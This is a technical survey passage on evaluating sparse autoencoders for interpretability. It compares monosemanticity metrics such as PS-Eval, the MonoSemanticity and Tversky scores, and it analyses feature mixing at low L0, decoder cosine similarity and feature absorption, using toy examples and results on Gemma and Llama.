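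Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compare several labelled concepts at once. For each latent and each of k concepts, they estimate the distribution f_i of the latent's activation strengths on inputs with that concept. They then measure how far apart the distributions are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}=H\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i\Big)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}H(f_i)\qquad D=\sqrt{\frac{\text{JSD}}{\log_2 k}}$$

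H is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 if the latent behaves identically for all concepts and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. An SAE's score is the average of D over its latents. On news articles labelled with four topics, the score was 0.37 for the neurons of Gemma 2 2B, 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents, and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. The order was the same on all four other datasets.

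This score uses an unusual notion of monosemanticity. A latent that fires weakly on every sports article and strongly on every business article gets a perfect score for those two topics, although it responds to both. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that a latent shared between concepts may still count as monosemantic if its activation strength distinguishes them.

The score is also unreliable for rare latents. Fereidouni and colleagues set D to 1 whenever all of a latent's activations belong to one concept. A latent that fires only once in the dataset always meets this condition, and one that fires on two random examples from four equally common topics meets it a quarter of the time. Wide, sparse dictionaries contain many rarely active latents, while neurons are active almost everywhere, so this rule could account for part of the gap between their scores. Reporting the score only for latents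 with a minimum number of activations would reduce the problem.

### Testing with ambiguous words

An ambiguous word can test whether a latent stands for one concept, because its spelling stays the same while its meaning changes. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build PS-Eval in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. PS-Eval contains 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a target word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the other half, such as "space" where astronauts walk and "space" between someone's teeth.

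For each sentence, the evaluator finds the latent with the highest activation at the target word. The SAE is right if the sentences in a same-meaning pair have the same top latent, or if the sentences in a different-meaning pair have different ones. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs the SAE gets right, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs it gets right. Precision is the share of pairs with the same top latent in which the target word has the same meaning, and F1 combines precision with recall.

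Minegishi and colleagues tested three public SAEs. The results are easier to interpret alongside two artificial cases, an SAE whose top latent depends only on the word and one whose top latent is random.

| SAE | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
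| Top latent depends only on the word | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Top latent is random | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The Gemma SAE has the same top latent in 74% of same-meaning pairs and 70% of different-meaning pairs, so its top latent barely distinguishes the two kinds of pair. An SAE that ignored meaning would score higher on F1. Specificity has the opposite weakness, since choosing latents at random gives a nearly perfect score. Minegishi and colleagues recommend using all the measures together, or either accuracy or F1 if an evaluator needs only one. Accuracy is the safer of the two because F1 favours an SAE that ignores meaning.

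The same caution applies to their results on depth. In GPT-2 small, specificity rose from about the sixth of twelve layers onwards, while reconstruction error and L0 got worse. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that the model resolves the meaning of ambiguous words gradually, and that reconstruction error alone would not have shown this. Their explanation is plausible, but specificity would also rise if the top latent became less consistent. The same ambiguity affects the results for SAEs trained on the output of the attention component, which had much higher specificity but a lower F1 than SAEs trained on other parts of the same layer.

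In PS-Eval's best-known result, ReLU had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although JumpReLU and TopK were designed to improve reconstruction at a given L0. This is evidence that designing an activation function to improve error and L0 does not necessarily make it better at separating meanings. It does not show that ReLU is the better activation function, because the SAEs differed widely in L0: 531 for ReLU, 729 to 831 for JumpReLU, and 190 to 760 for TopK. The layer has only 768 dimensions, so most of these SAEs were barely sparse. One caption in the appendix ranks JumpReLU first, but the text beside it describes an experiment on width. In that experiment, accuracy improved with width until the dictionary was about 64 times as wide as the layer, and then levelled off.

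Looking only at the top latent can also underrate an SAE. If the same latent fires most strongly on the word "space" in every sense, PS-Eval counts a failure, even when weaker latents for astronomy and for gaps distinguish the meanings. The score also depends on how finely the labels divide meanings. PS-Eval treats an open space in a jungle and the space between someone's teeth as the same meaning, so an SAE with separate top latents for clearings and narrow gaps loses a point.

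### Comparing the inputs that activate a latent

Labels exist for only a few concepts, and most latents match none of them. For vision models, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, avoid labels by checking whether the images that activate a latent look alike. A separate image model, the encoder, turns each image into a vector called an embedding. The MonoSemanticity score (MS) is the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both activate the latent:

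$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m}$$

ã_n is the latent's activation on image n, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and s_nm is the cosine similarity of the embeddings of images n and m. This formula is the version in the released code, as given in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The formula printed by Pach and colleagues divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, a latent fully active on 1% of the images could score at most about 0.0001, but their published scores go up to 1.

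The score agrees with human judgement when two units' scores differ by a large amount. Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 most strongly activating images for each of two units and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The majority choice matched the score in 79% of 1,000 comparisons, but in only about 56% of those where the scores differed by less than 0.1. Since participants saw only the strongest activations, the study provides little evidence about the weak ones.

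MS depends strongly on the encoder. Some encoders produce embeddings that all point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated images have high cosine similarity. Filus and Pokuciński measured an average cosine similarity between images of 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. MS was also highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3, whichever model the SAE was trained on.

A unit that is equally active on all images scores this average, which *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* calls the uniform level. In Pach and colleagues' data, the neurons in the last layer of a CLIP model averaged 0.01 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model. The latents of one SAE averaged 0.23 with DINOv2 and 0.62 with CLIP. With DINOv2, the SAE's improvement is 22% of the distance from the neurons' score to 1, and with CLIP it is 27%, so most of the apparent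 difference between the encoders disappears when the improvement is measured this way. Some of the improvement over neurons does not depend on learned directions. In the study of Earth embeddings, SAEs with frozen decoders achieved 83% to 87% of the trained SAEs' gain over the uniform level.

MS also changes with sparsity and width. In one of Pach and colleagues' experiments, raising the number of active latents allowed per image from 1 to 50 lowered the average MS from 0.37 to 0.07 and raised the variance explained from 31% to 75%. Widening another SAE from 4 to 64 times the size of the layer raised the score of its best latent from 0.89 to 1.00 but lowered the average from 0.23 to 0.13, so which width looks better depends on which score is reported. Even a perfect score can mean little, because latents in a wide SAE may fire on very few images. If a latent fires on only two, its MS is just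 the similarity of that pair. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) reports both the mean and the median over all active latents, which at least limits the influence of a few extreme ones.

### Similarity without an encoder

Filus and Pokuciński proposed the Tversky score to avoid depending on an encoder. They describe each image by the set of latents that are active on it, counting a latent as active if it exceeds its average value on the training data. For two images with sets A and B, the similarity is the number of latents they share divided by the number active on either:

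$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

A latent's score is the average of J over pairs of images on which it is active. The reasoning is that a latent for birds' wings should fire on images that also activate latents for beaks and feathers, while a polysemantic latent should fire on images with little else in common.

Each latent's score therefore depends on all the other latents, and so on L0 and width. In a TopK SAE, two images that activate the same latent share at least that one and have at most 2K − 1 distinct active latents between them, so the lowest possible score is 1/(2K − 1). This is 0.053 for K = 10 and 0.008 for K = 64. In an SAE with K = 64, Filus and Pokuciński show a clearly polysemantic latent, active on animals, textures, boats and food, with a score of 0.05. With K = 10, even a latent whose images had nothing else in common would score higher than that. They report that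 TopK SAEs with K = 10 scored much higher than those with larger K, but some of that difference comes from the formula.

Dictionary width changes how much overlap occurs by chance. Suppose each image activates 64 latents, and latents fire independently and equally often. Two images that both activate a given latent would then have an average J of about 0.03 in a dictionary of 1,536 latents and 0.01 in one of 6,144. A wider dictionary may also replace one "feather" latent with several narrower ones. Two bird images would then share fewer latents, and the score of the "wing" latent would fall even if that latent had not changed. The Tversky score is therefore easiest to interpret when comparing latents within one SAE. Comparisons between SAEs need the same L0 and width, or at least an estimate of chance overlap for each SAE.

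Within a single SAE, the two similarity scores often rank latents similarly, but their rank correlation ranged from 0.22 for an SAE trained on CLIP with K = 10 to 0.93 for one trained on DINOv3. In one DINOv3 SAE, a latent that fired on islands and musical instruments had a Tversky score of 0.12, while one that fired on animals, textures, boats and food had a score of 0.05. Both had MS scores of about 0.3, with the second latent's slightly higher.

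Filus and Pokuciński also compared both scores with the effect of removing latents. They trained a classifier on each SAE's latents, removed the latents most important for one class, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. When they removed the four most important latents, accuracy loss correlated more strongly with the average Tversky score than with the average MS on CLIP (0.86 against 0.65), but less strongly on BLIP2 (0.62 against 0.75). A low K tended to raise both the Tversky score and the loss from removing a few latents, so part of their correlation may reflect sparsity.

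### One latent with opposite scores

Suppose a latent fires on every occurrence of the word "bat" and nowhere else, equally strongly for the animal and the cricket bat, and is always the most active latent on that word. Given the description "the word bat", a judge would classify all 14 texts in a SAEBench-style test correctly, for a score of 1. PS-Eval would count every pair that contrasts the animal with the cricket bat as an error, because the same latent is most active for both meanings. The Jensen–Shannon score for the concepts "animals" and "sport" would be 0 on texts that contain the word, because the latent fires equally strongly for both.

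The scores conflict because the description is based on the written word, while PS-Eval and the labels are based on its meaning. The latent is monosemantic for someone studying how a model recognises words, but it is polysemantic for someone who wants to find text about animals, and for them its perfect automated interpretability score is misleading. Even a test of how well the latent finds text about the animal can miss the problem, because the latent's accuracy is close to 1 when the other texts are random but falls to 0.5 when they are about cricket bats.

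## Checking whether a low L0 has mixed features together

The "bat" latent got conflicting scores because the tests differed in which concept they expected it to match. Scores can also conflict when the concepts are clear. An SAE limited to a few latents per input can lower its reconstruction error by combining parts of several correlated features in one direction, which researchers call feature mixing or hedging. This fault is easy to miss because it improves the reconstruction score that evaluators usually plot against L0.

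### Two features and one latent

Suppose a model has only two features, f₀ and f₁, with perpendicular directions of length 1. They are active together on 40% of inputs, each is active alone on 10%, and neither is active on the other 40%. An SAE has two latents, but only one may fire on any input, and its weight cannot be negative. The true dictionary contains f₀ and f₁, while a mixed dictionary contains f₀ and the direction halfway between them, (f₀ + f₁)/√2.

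| Active features | Probability | Squared error, true dictionary | Squared error, mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Only f₀ | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only f₁ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected error | | 0.40 | 0.05 |

When both features are active, the true dictionary can represent only one of them, while the mixed latent points along their sum and reconstructs it exactly. The mixed dictionary does worse only when f₁ is active alone. Both dictionaries have an L0 of 0.6, since one latent fires whenever any feature is active, but the mixed one explains 90% of the variance and the true one 20%. An evaluator comparing reconstruction at equal L0 would choose the mixed dictionary over the true one.

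If two latents are allowed to fire, the true dictionary's error drops to zero, with an L0 of 1.0. The mixed dictionary's error stays at 0.05, because removing the unwanted f₀ from the mixed latent would require a negative weight. The ranking therefore reverses even though both dictionaries are unchanged.

The mixed latent fires exactly when f₁ is active, so it gets a perfect score as a detector of f₁ on any metric based on when latents fire. But its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with f₁, and the same with f₀. Comparing directions would reveal this fault, as would trying to strengthen f₁ in the model by adding the latent's direction, because that adds an equal amount of f₀.

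The other latent matches f₀'s direction perfectly but fires on only a fifth of the inputs that contain f₀, because the mixed latent fires on the rest. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a similar gap, in which a decoder direction is correct but TopK almost never selects the matching encoder entry.

### Why training leaves the true dictionary

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that such mixing follows from the training objective. Theorem F.1 covers two perpendicular features and an SAE that can fire only one latent at a time. If the features ever occur together, the dictionary with the lowest expected squared error mixes them.

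Theorem F.2 extends the argument to any number of features and a TopK SAE that fires K latents. It shows that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum whenever some inputs have more than K active features. The proof tilts one latent slightly away from its own feature i towards another feature j:

$$l_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{f_i+\varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

Let A be the event that latent i fires while feature j is active but latent j has missed the cut. On those inputs, the tilt recovers a little of the missing feature. On other inputs where latent i fires, the tilt costs something, but only in proportion to ε². Where latent i does not fire, the tilt changes nothing. For small ε, the change in expected error is therefore

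$$\Delta \approx -2\varepsilon\, P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

where m_i and m_j are the strengths of the two features. Both strengths are positive, so a small enough tilt always lowers the error. In the two-feature example, tilting the f₁ latent by ε = 0.1 reduces the expected error from 0.40 to 0.32. Starting the training at the correct answer would not help, because the gradient leads away from it.

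Both theorems assume perpendicular features, an encoder with the same weights as the decoder, and no biases. Under these assumptions, mixing features lowers the error as long as they sometimes occur together, even if they are uncorrelated. If f₀ and f₁ were independent and each active half the time, the mixed dictionary's error would be 0.125, half the true dictionary's 0.25.

### Experiments with known features

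The experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* use full SAEs, with biases and separate encoder weights. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy model with five perpendicular features, each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. Feature f₀ was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. They then initialized another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for f₁ to f₄ each gained a positive component of f₀ but no component of one another.

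When the researchers made the correlations negative, the same latents took on a negative component of f₀. This may be the more troubling result for language, where most pairs of topics exclude each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative Harry Potter component. The mixing grew as the correlation strengthened and as L0 fell. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

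With zero correlation, however, they found no mixing, although the theorems predict some. The theorems also cannot explain the negative components, because their formula always favours a positive tilt. The decoder bias probably accounts for both results. It can supply the average amount of a feature that the latents leave out, so that tilting a latent helps only if the missing amount varies with that latent's activity. If r_j is the part of feature j that the active latents miss, and z_i is the activation of latent i, the slope of the error at zero tilt becomes

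$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_j, z_i)$$

BatchTopK in effect applies one threshold to every latent, so whether it misses a feature depends on that feature's own strength. The covariance is therefore zero for independent features, and nothing tilts the latent. For features that exclude each other, the covariance and the tilt are both negative. In an ordinary TopK SAE, latents compete for places on each input, so even independent features could mix.

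The larger toy model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, random correlations, and a true L0 of 11. Again, an SAE trained at the true L0 recovered every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features together, and the mixing was worst in latents for frequent features. Over 100,000 samples, this SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, also limited to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88.

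The trained SAEs reconstruct inputs better than the correct dictionary at every L0 below 11. This result is most misleading at an L0 of 1, where *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, an online companion to the paper, finds virtually no relation between the trained latents and the true features. A sparsity–reconstruction curve would rank a training method that always found the correct features below existing methods at every L0 under the true L0.

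When L0 is too low, the correct dictionary has a bad sparsity–reconstruction curve, so a good curve is not necessary. This goes further than the earlier objection that a good curve is necessary but not sufficient. The curve is still a fair measure of how efficiently an SAE compresses activations.

Larger and messier synthetic data show a similar pattern. In SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that strengthening the correlations between features raised explained variance but made latents slightly less accurate at detecting their features. An evaluator who looked only at explained variance would have seen an improvement.

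### When L0 is too high

Setting L0 too high can also mix features. At an L0 of 18, the SAE trained on the 50-feature model did so, although many of its latents were still correct. Below the true L0, mixed directions give a lower loss than correct ones, whereas above it, many dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well and the loss does not distinguish between them.

If every latent may fire on every input, any set of directions that spans the space can reconstruct the inputs, because the decoder bias can be chosen to make all the weights positive. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes a related limit from classical results on sparse coding. For a given dictionary, a code with m active entries is guaranteed to be unique if every set of 2m or fewer directions is linearly independent. This condition becomes harder to meet as m grows.

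The online post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* compares the effects of setting an SAE's L0 too low and too high, using a model with 20 features and a true L0 of 5. At an L0 of 4, the SAE no longer had a separate latent for f₀ and spread it over all the others. At 6, some latents were slightly wrong, with no systematic pattern, and at 8 most were badly wrong. Too low an L0 did the most damage to latents for frequent features, while too high an L0 did the most damage to those for rare ones.

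An SAE with a much denser code can reconstruct its input very well while recovering almost none of the true features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on synthetic data with 256 known features. The SAEs reached nearly the lowest possible reconstruction error with about ten times as many active latents as active features. Across all runs, only 0.42% of the features had a matching latent, defined as one with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

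Training also recovers more easily from an L0 that is too high than from one that is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50-feature model while gradually moving L0 to the correct value of 11. An SAE that started at 20 ended with the correct features, but one that started at 2 kept many incorrect latents. When searching for a good L0 within a single training run, it is therefore better to start high and lower it.

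Combining a low and a high L0 in one loss may also help. In the post's 20-feature model, an SAE trained on the reconstruction error at L0 4 plus 20 times the error at L0 8 recovered every feature. When the two errors were weighted equally, some mixing remained.

The correct L0 also depends on the width of the dictionary. An SAE with 25 latents cannot represent all 50 features in the toy model. It does best by representing the 25 most frequent, whose combined L0 is 7.6. Its latents were cleanest near that L0, though the narrow width still caused some mixing. Similarly, the SynthSAEBench data have an L0 of 34, but an L0 of about 25 suited most of the SAEs with 4,096 latents.

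### Decoder pairwise cosine similarity

In a real language model nobody knows the true L0, so an evaluator needs a sign of mixing that does not require known features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose to look for it in the decoder. If many latents have absorbed a piece of the same feature, their directions should overlap more than they otherwise would. Decoder pairwise cosine similarity is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the h latents:

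$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(W_{\text{dec},i},\,W_{\text{dec},j})\big|$$

In the two-feature example, c_dec is 0 for the true dictionary and 0.71 for the mixed one. In the 50-feature model, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and it was still lowest at roughly that L0 when the researchers compressed the features into 40 dimensions, where they had to overlap. Computing c_dec takes only the decoder weights, but a single value means little, so the evaluator has to train SAEs of the same width on the same activations at several L0 values and see where c_dec starts to rise.

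Theorem G.1 in *Sparse but Wrong* shows that if latents i and j contain shares γ_i and γ_j of the same feature g, and the features are otherwise perpendicular, the latents' cosine similarity is γ_iγ_j. Because the shares are multiplied, mild mixing barely changes c_dec. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017. If every latent had γ = 0.3, the average would rise to about 0.09, but with γ = 0.1 it would only reach about 0.018. Mixing is also hard to detect when it is confined to a few latents. If one latent in ten had γ = 0.3, only 1% of pairs would be affected, and the average would still round to 0.017.

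c_dec can be low even when latents mix features. For example, the directions (f₀ + f₁)/√2 and (f₀ − f₁)/√2 both mix f₀ and f₁, but their c_dec is 0 because they are perpendicular. More generally, rotating a whole dictionary changes every direction in it but leaves c_dec the same. Random directions also have a low c_dec, and Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs with frozen random decoders can be competitive with trained ones.

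Some training methods reduce c_dec directly. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes one called OrtSAE, which penalises high cosine similarity between decoder directions, and *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds a penalty on their squared dot products. For SAEs trained this way, c_dec partly reflects the strength of the penalty, so it is no longer an independent check.

A high c_dec does not prove that an SAE has mixed features, since the language model itself may store related features in overlapping directions. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, correlated features were perpendicular when there was room and close together when there was not, while anti-correlated features tended to point in opposite directions.

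*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) found similar overlaps with realistic correlations. The researchers trained autoencoders to compress records of which of 10,000 words appeared in each Wikipedia passage. Under strong compression, or with a penalty on large weights, words that occur together received similar directions. This overlap was useful because the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". An SAE that copied these directions faithfully would have a raised c_dec, and the same correlations also cause mixing. Comparing SAEs at the same site helps because the model's own overlaps do not change with the SAE's L0, but it cannot fully separate the effect of those overlaps on c_dec from the effect of mixing.

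### Evidence from Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens and used three random seeds for each L0. They compared c_dec with performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a classifier predicts a labelled concept from only a few latents.

For Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum, as in the toy models. For Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was almost flat over a long range above that, with its minimum somewhere in the flat part. In both models, the bend where the sharp rise begins was at an L0 of about 200, where sparse probing also worked best. The bend is more informative than the exact minimum, because noise could easily shift the minimum along a flat curve.

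On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. At higher L0s, c_dec rose less for the JumpReLU SAEs, and they did much better at probing than the BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU's separate thresholds are the reason.

They found further evidence for this by projecting activations onto the decoder directions of the BatchTopK SAEs. Mixed latents should overlap with many unrelated inputs and so give a wide spread of projections around zero. The spread was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and narrow at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but a separate hump of large projections appeared. They interpret this as some latents firing too often while others still fired too rarely. If so, the best L0 for an SAE is a compromise between latents, and there may be no value at which all of them are clean.

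The best evidence that a low L0 mixes features in language models, as well as in toy data, is that probing performance peaks at the bend in c_dec. This evidence is indirect, because changing L0 also changes how often each latent fires, which alone can affect probing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) provides separate evidence that very sparse SAEs are worse for probing. It found that SAEs with a higher L0 tended to give better probes on Gemma 2 9B, while width hardly mattered.

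Lower L0 values score better on other metrics. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found no L0 that was best for every task and recommended 50 to 150 as a compromise. Lower values often made latents easier for people to interpret, while higher values did better on several tests of whether latents separate concepts. The two-feature example suggests one reason for the conflict. A mixed latent can fire in a clear pattern, so interpretability scores based on firing may remain high even when L0 is so low that the directions are wrong.

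Most public SAEs are sparser than the c_dec results suggest they should be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed those listed on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and found that most had an L0 below 100. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports target L0 ranges of about 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150 for the newer Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. These low L0s are a reason to test the SAEs for mixing, but they do not establish that the SAEs are faulty. Nobody has shown that an L0 of 200 is also right for the Gemma 3 models, and the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs differ in width and training loss from those in the c_dec experiments.

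Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider c_dec better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding the best one, because some curves have broad minima. c_dec also doesn't always agree with probing, particularly at high L0. They recommend using both where labelled data exist, and see the strongest case for c_dec in fields such as biology and chemistry, where labels may not exist. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise c_dec, which worked well on toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

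### What depends on linear features

These arguments all assume that each feature is a single direction that is either active or not. The theorems and the main toy experiments also use perpendicular directions. SAEs trained at the wrong L0 failed even under these favorable conditions, so non-linear features are not needed to explain the failure. But if the first assumption is wrong, it is much less clear what the correct L0 is or what c_dec measures.

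*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) studies concepts that lie along curves and surfaces, such as ages, temperatures and colours. An SAE can represent such a concept with a small group of latents that are active together and span the whole shape, or with many latents that each cover a small region. The number of active latents depends on the shape's dimension and on how the SAE divides up the shape, so counting the concepts present in an input does not give the correct L0.

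Overlap between decoder directions is also harder to interpret. Suppose an SAE has one latent pointing at each day on the weekday circle that Engels and colleagues found, and the days are evenly spaced. The average absolute cosine similarity among those seven latents is 0.58, which would look like severe mixing by the logic of c_dec, even though each latent responds to exactly one day.

L0 still matters for curved features. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on sparse mixtures of known shapes in 128 dimensions and tested how well a small group of latents could reconstruct each shape. Reconstruction was best with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents. With more, many redundant latents fired at each point and became less specific. Even a suitable L0 may not be enough to recover the true features, because Cui et al. (2026), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*,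 conclude from a theoretical analysis that SAEs generally recover them in full only when they are extremely sparse.

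## Checking for absorbed and split features

An SAE with a well-chosen L0 can still have latents that fail to fire when they should. This can happen when one concept always implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". Firing a latent for each is redundant, so an SAE can fire one fewer by keeping the general latent off whenever the specific one is on. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this "feature absorption". It becomes more common as dictionaries widen, but dictionaries that are too narrow mix features instead.

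### Animals and dogs

Suppose the feature "animal" is active on 20% of inputs and "dog" is active on 5%, all of which also activate "animal". The two features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and each is active at strength 1. An SAE can give each feature its own latent, or the dog latent can carry both directions so that the animal latent stays inactive on dog inputs.

| | Separate latents | Absorbed |
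|---|---|---|
| Latents that fire on a dog | Animal and dog | Dog |
| L0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Share of animals the animal latent catches | 100% | 75% |

The absorbed dictionary is a fifth sparser and reconstructs perfectly, so it does better on the sparsity–reconstruction curve, even though its animal latent misses every dog. An automated interpretability score would hardly change. If 5% of texts are about dogs, a judge given the description "animals" would make about one mistake per two SAEBench tests of 14 texts each, for an average score of 0.96. Switching off the animal latent to remove the concept from the model would leave it in place for every dog.

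The animal latent's direction is still correct, but its encoder has changed from "animal" to "animal minus dog", so it gives 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs. The dog latent fires correctly, but its direction now includes "animal".

Chanin and colleagues prove that training favours this arrangement by moving gradually from one dictionary to the other. At stage δ, which runs from 0 to 1, the animal latent's encoder is animal − δ·dog and the dog latent's direction is dog + δ·animal. On a dog, the animal latent fires at 1 − δ and the dog latent at 1, so the reconstruction is exact at every stage:

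$$(1-\delta)\,\text{animal}+(\text{dog}+\delta\,\text{animal})=\text{animal}+\text{dog}$$

Meanwhile, the expected L1 penalty falls steadily from 0.25 to 0.20. L0 drops only at the end, when the animal latent stops firing. The proof assumes the dog latent's direction can grow longer than 1, which many SAEs don't allow. In those SAEs the dog latent has to fire at √2, so the penalty falls only to 0.22, which is still below the 0.25 without absorption. A TopK SAE has no penalty to reduce, but absorption frees one of its k places for another latent, which lowers the reconstruction error.

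Trained toy SAEs behave as the proof predicts. An SAE trained on four independent features recovered all of them. When one feature depended on another, the SAE absorbed the general one and still recovered the two unrelated features. Varying the general feature's strength produced partial absorption, in which the general latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 alongside the specific one. The hierarchy doesn't have to be strict. When the specific feature appeared on its own 5% of the time, the general latent still dropped to 0.67 whenever both features were active. The online post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that absorption disappears in such models if the encoder and decoder share weights. This fits the proof, because absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ.

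### The first-letter test

To look for absorption in a language model, an evaluator needs a concept that has reliable labels and that the model can be shown to use. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a token, which Gemma 2 2B names accurately after a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T". For each letter, they trained a logistic regression probe on the model's activations to get a direction they could compare with the latents.

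One SAE at layer 3 has a latent that looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". Instead, a latent for variants of the word "short" fires. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of the S direction. Setting this latent to zero made the model much less confident that "short" starts with S. Zeroing it had no significant effect once the S component had been removed from its direction, so the model was relying on this latent, rather than the main one, to identify the first letter of "short".

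The metric generalises this case. For each letter, the evaluator identifies the main latents, starting with the best single one and adding others as long as each raises a classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. The evaluator then collects the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent activates. For each token, the evaluator estimates how much zeroing each latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter relative to the other letters. The token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

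In the animal example, the animal latent alone has an F1 of 0.86, and adding the dog latent raises it to 1. Because this gain exceeds the 0.03 threshold, the metric would count the dog latent as a second main latent and report no absorption. By the same arithmetic, a lone specific latent counts as absorbing only if it takes over less than about 6% of the general concept's cases. This limit suits spelling, where a single word is a tiny share of the words that start with its letter. For broader concepts, an evaluator should report the number of main latents next to the absorption rate.

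Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate rose with width and sparsity and varied a lot between letters. None of the SAEs matched the probes. At low L0, the letter latents rarely fired on the wrong tokens but missed many of the right ones, and at high L0 this pattern reversed.

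The metric probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents are inactive and one other latent dominates in their place. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so zeroing latents at the original token has no effect.

### Measuring partial absorption

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the effect on the model's answer with each latent's contribution along the probe direction p. A latent that fires at strength a_i and has direction d_i contributes a_i(d_i · p). If the main latents supply less of p than the original activation contains, the token's score is

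$$\text{absorption}=\frac{A}{A+M}$$

where M is the main latents' total contribution and A is the total from other latents that contribute positively. The score is 1 if the main latents are silent and others supply the direction. It is about 0.78 in the toy model where the general latent fired at 0.22. The SAE's score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly, with a zero wherever the main latents supply enough.

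This version works at every layer and allows several latents to share the absorption, but it no longer checks whether the model uses them. With the published settings, any positive contribution counts, so chance overlaps between directions can raise the score, especially at high L0. But Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0, which chance overlaps cannot explain.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports full and fractional absorption separately and extends the test from letters to families of concepts. It counts absorption as full only if the main latents are inactive and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the probe direction.

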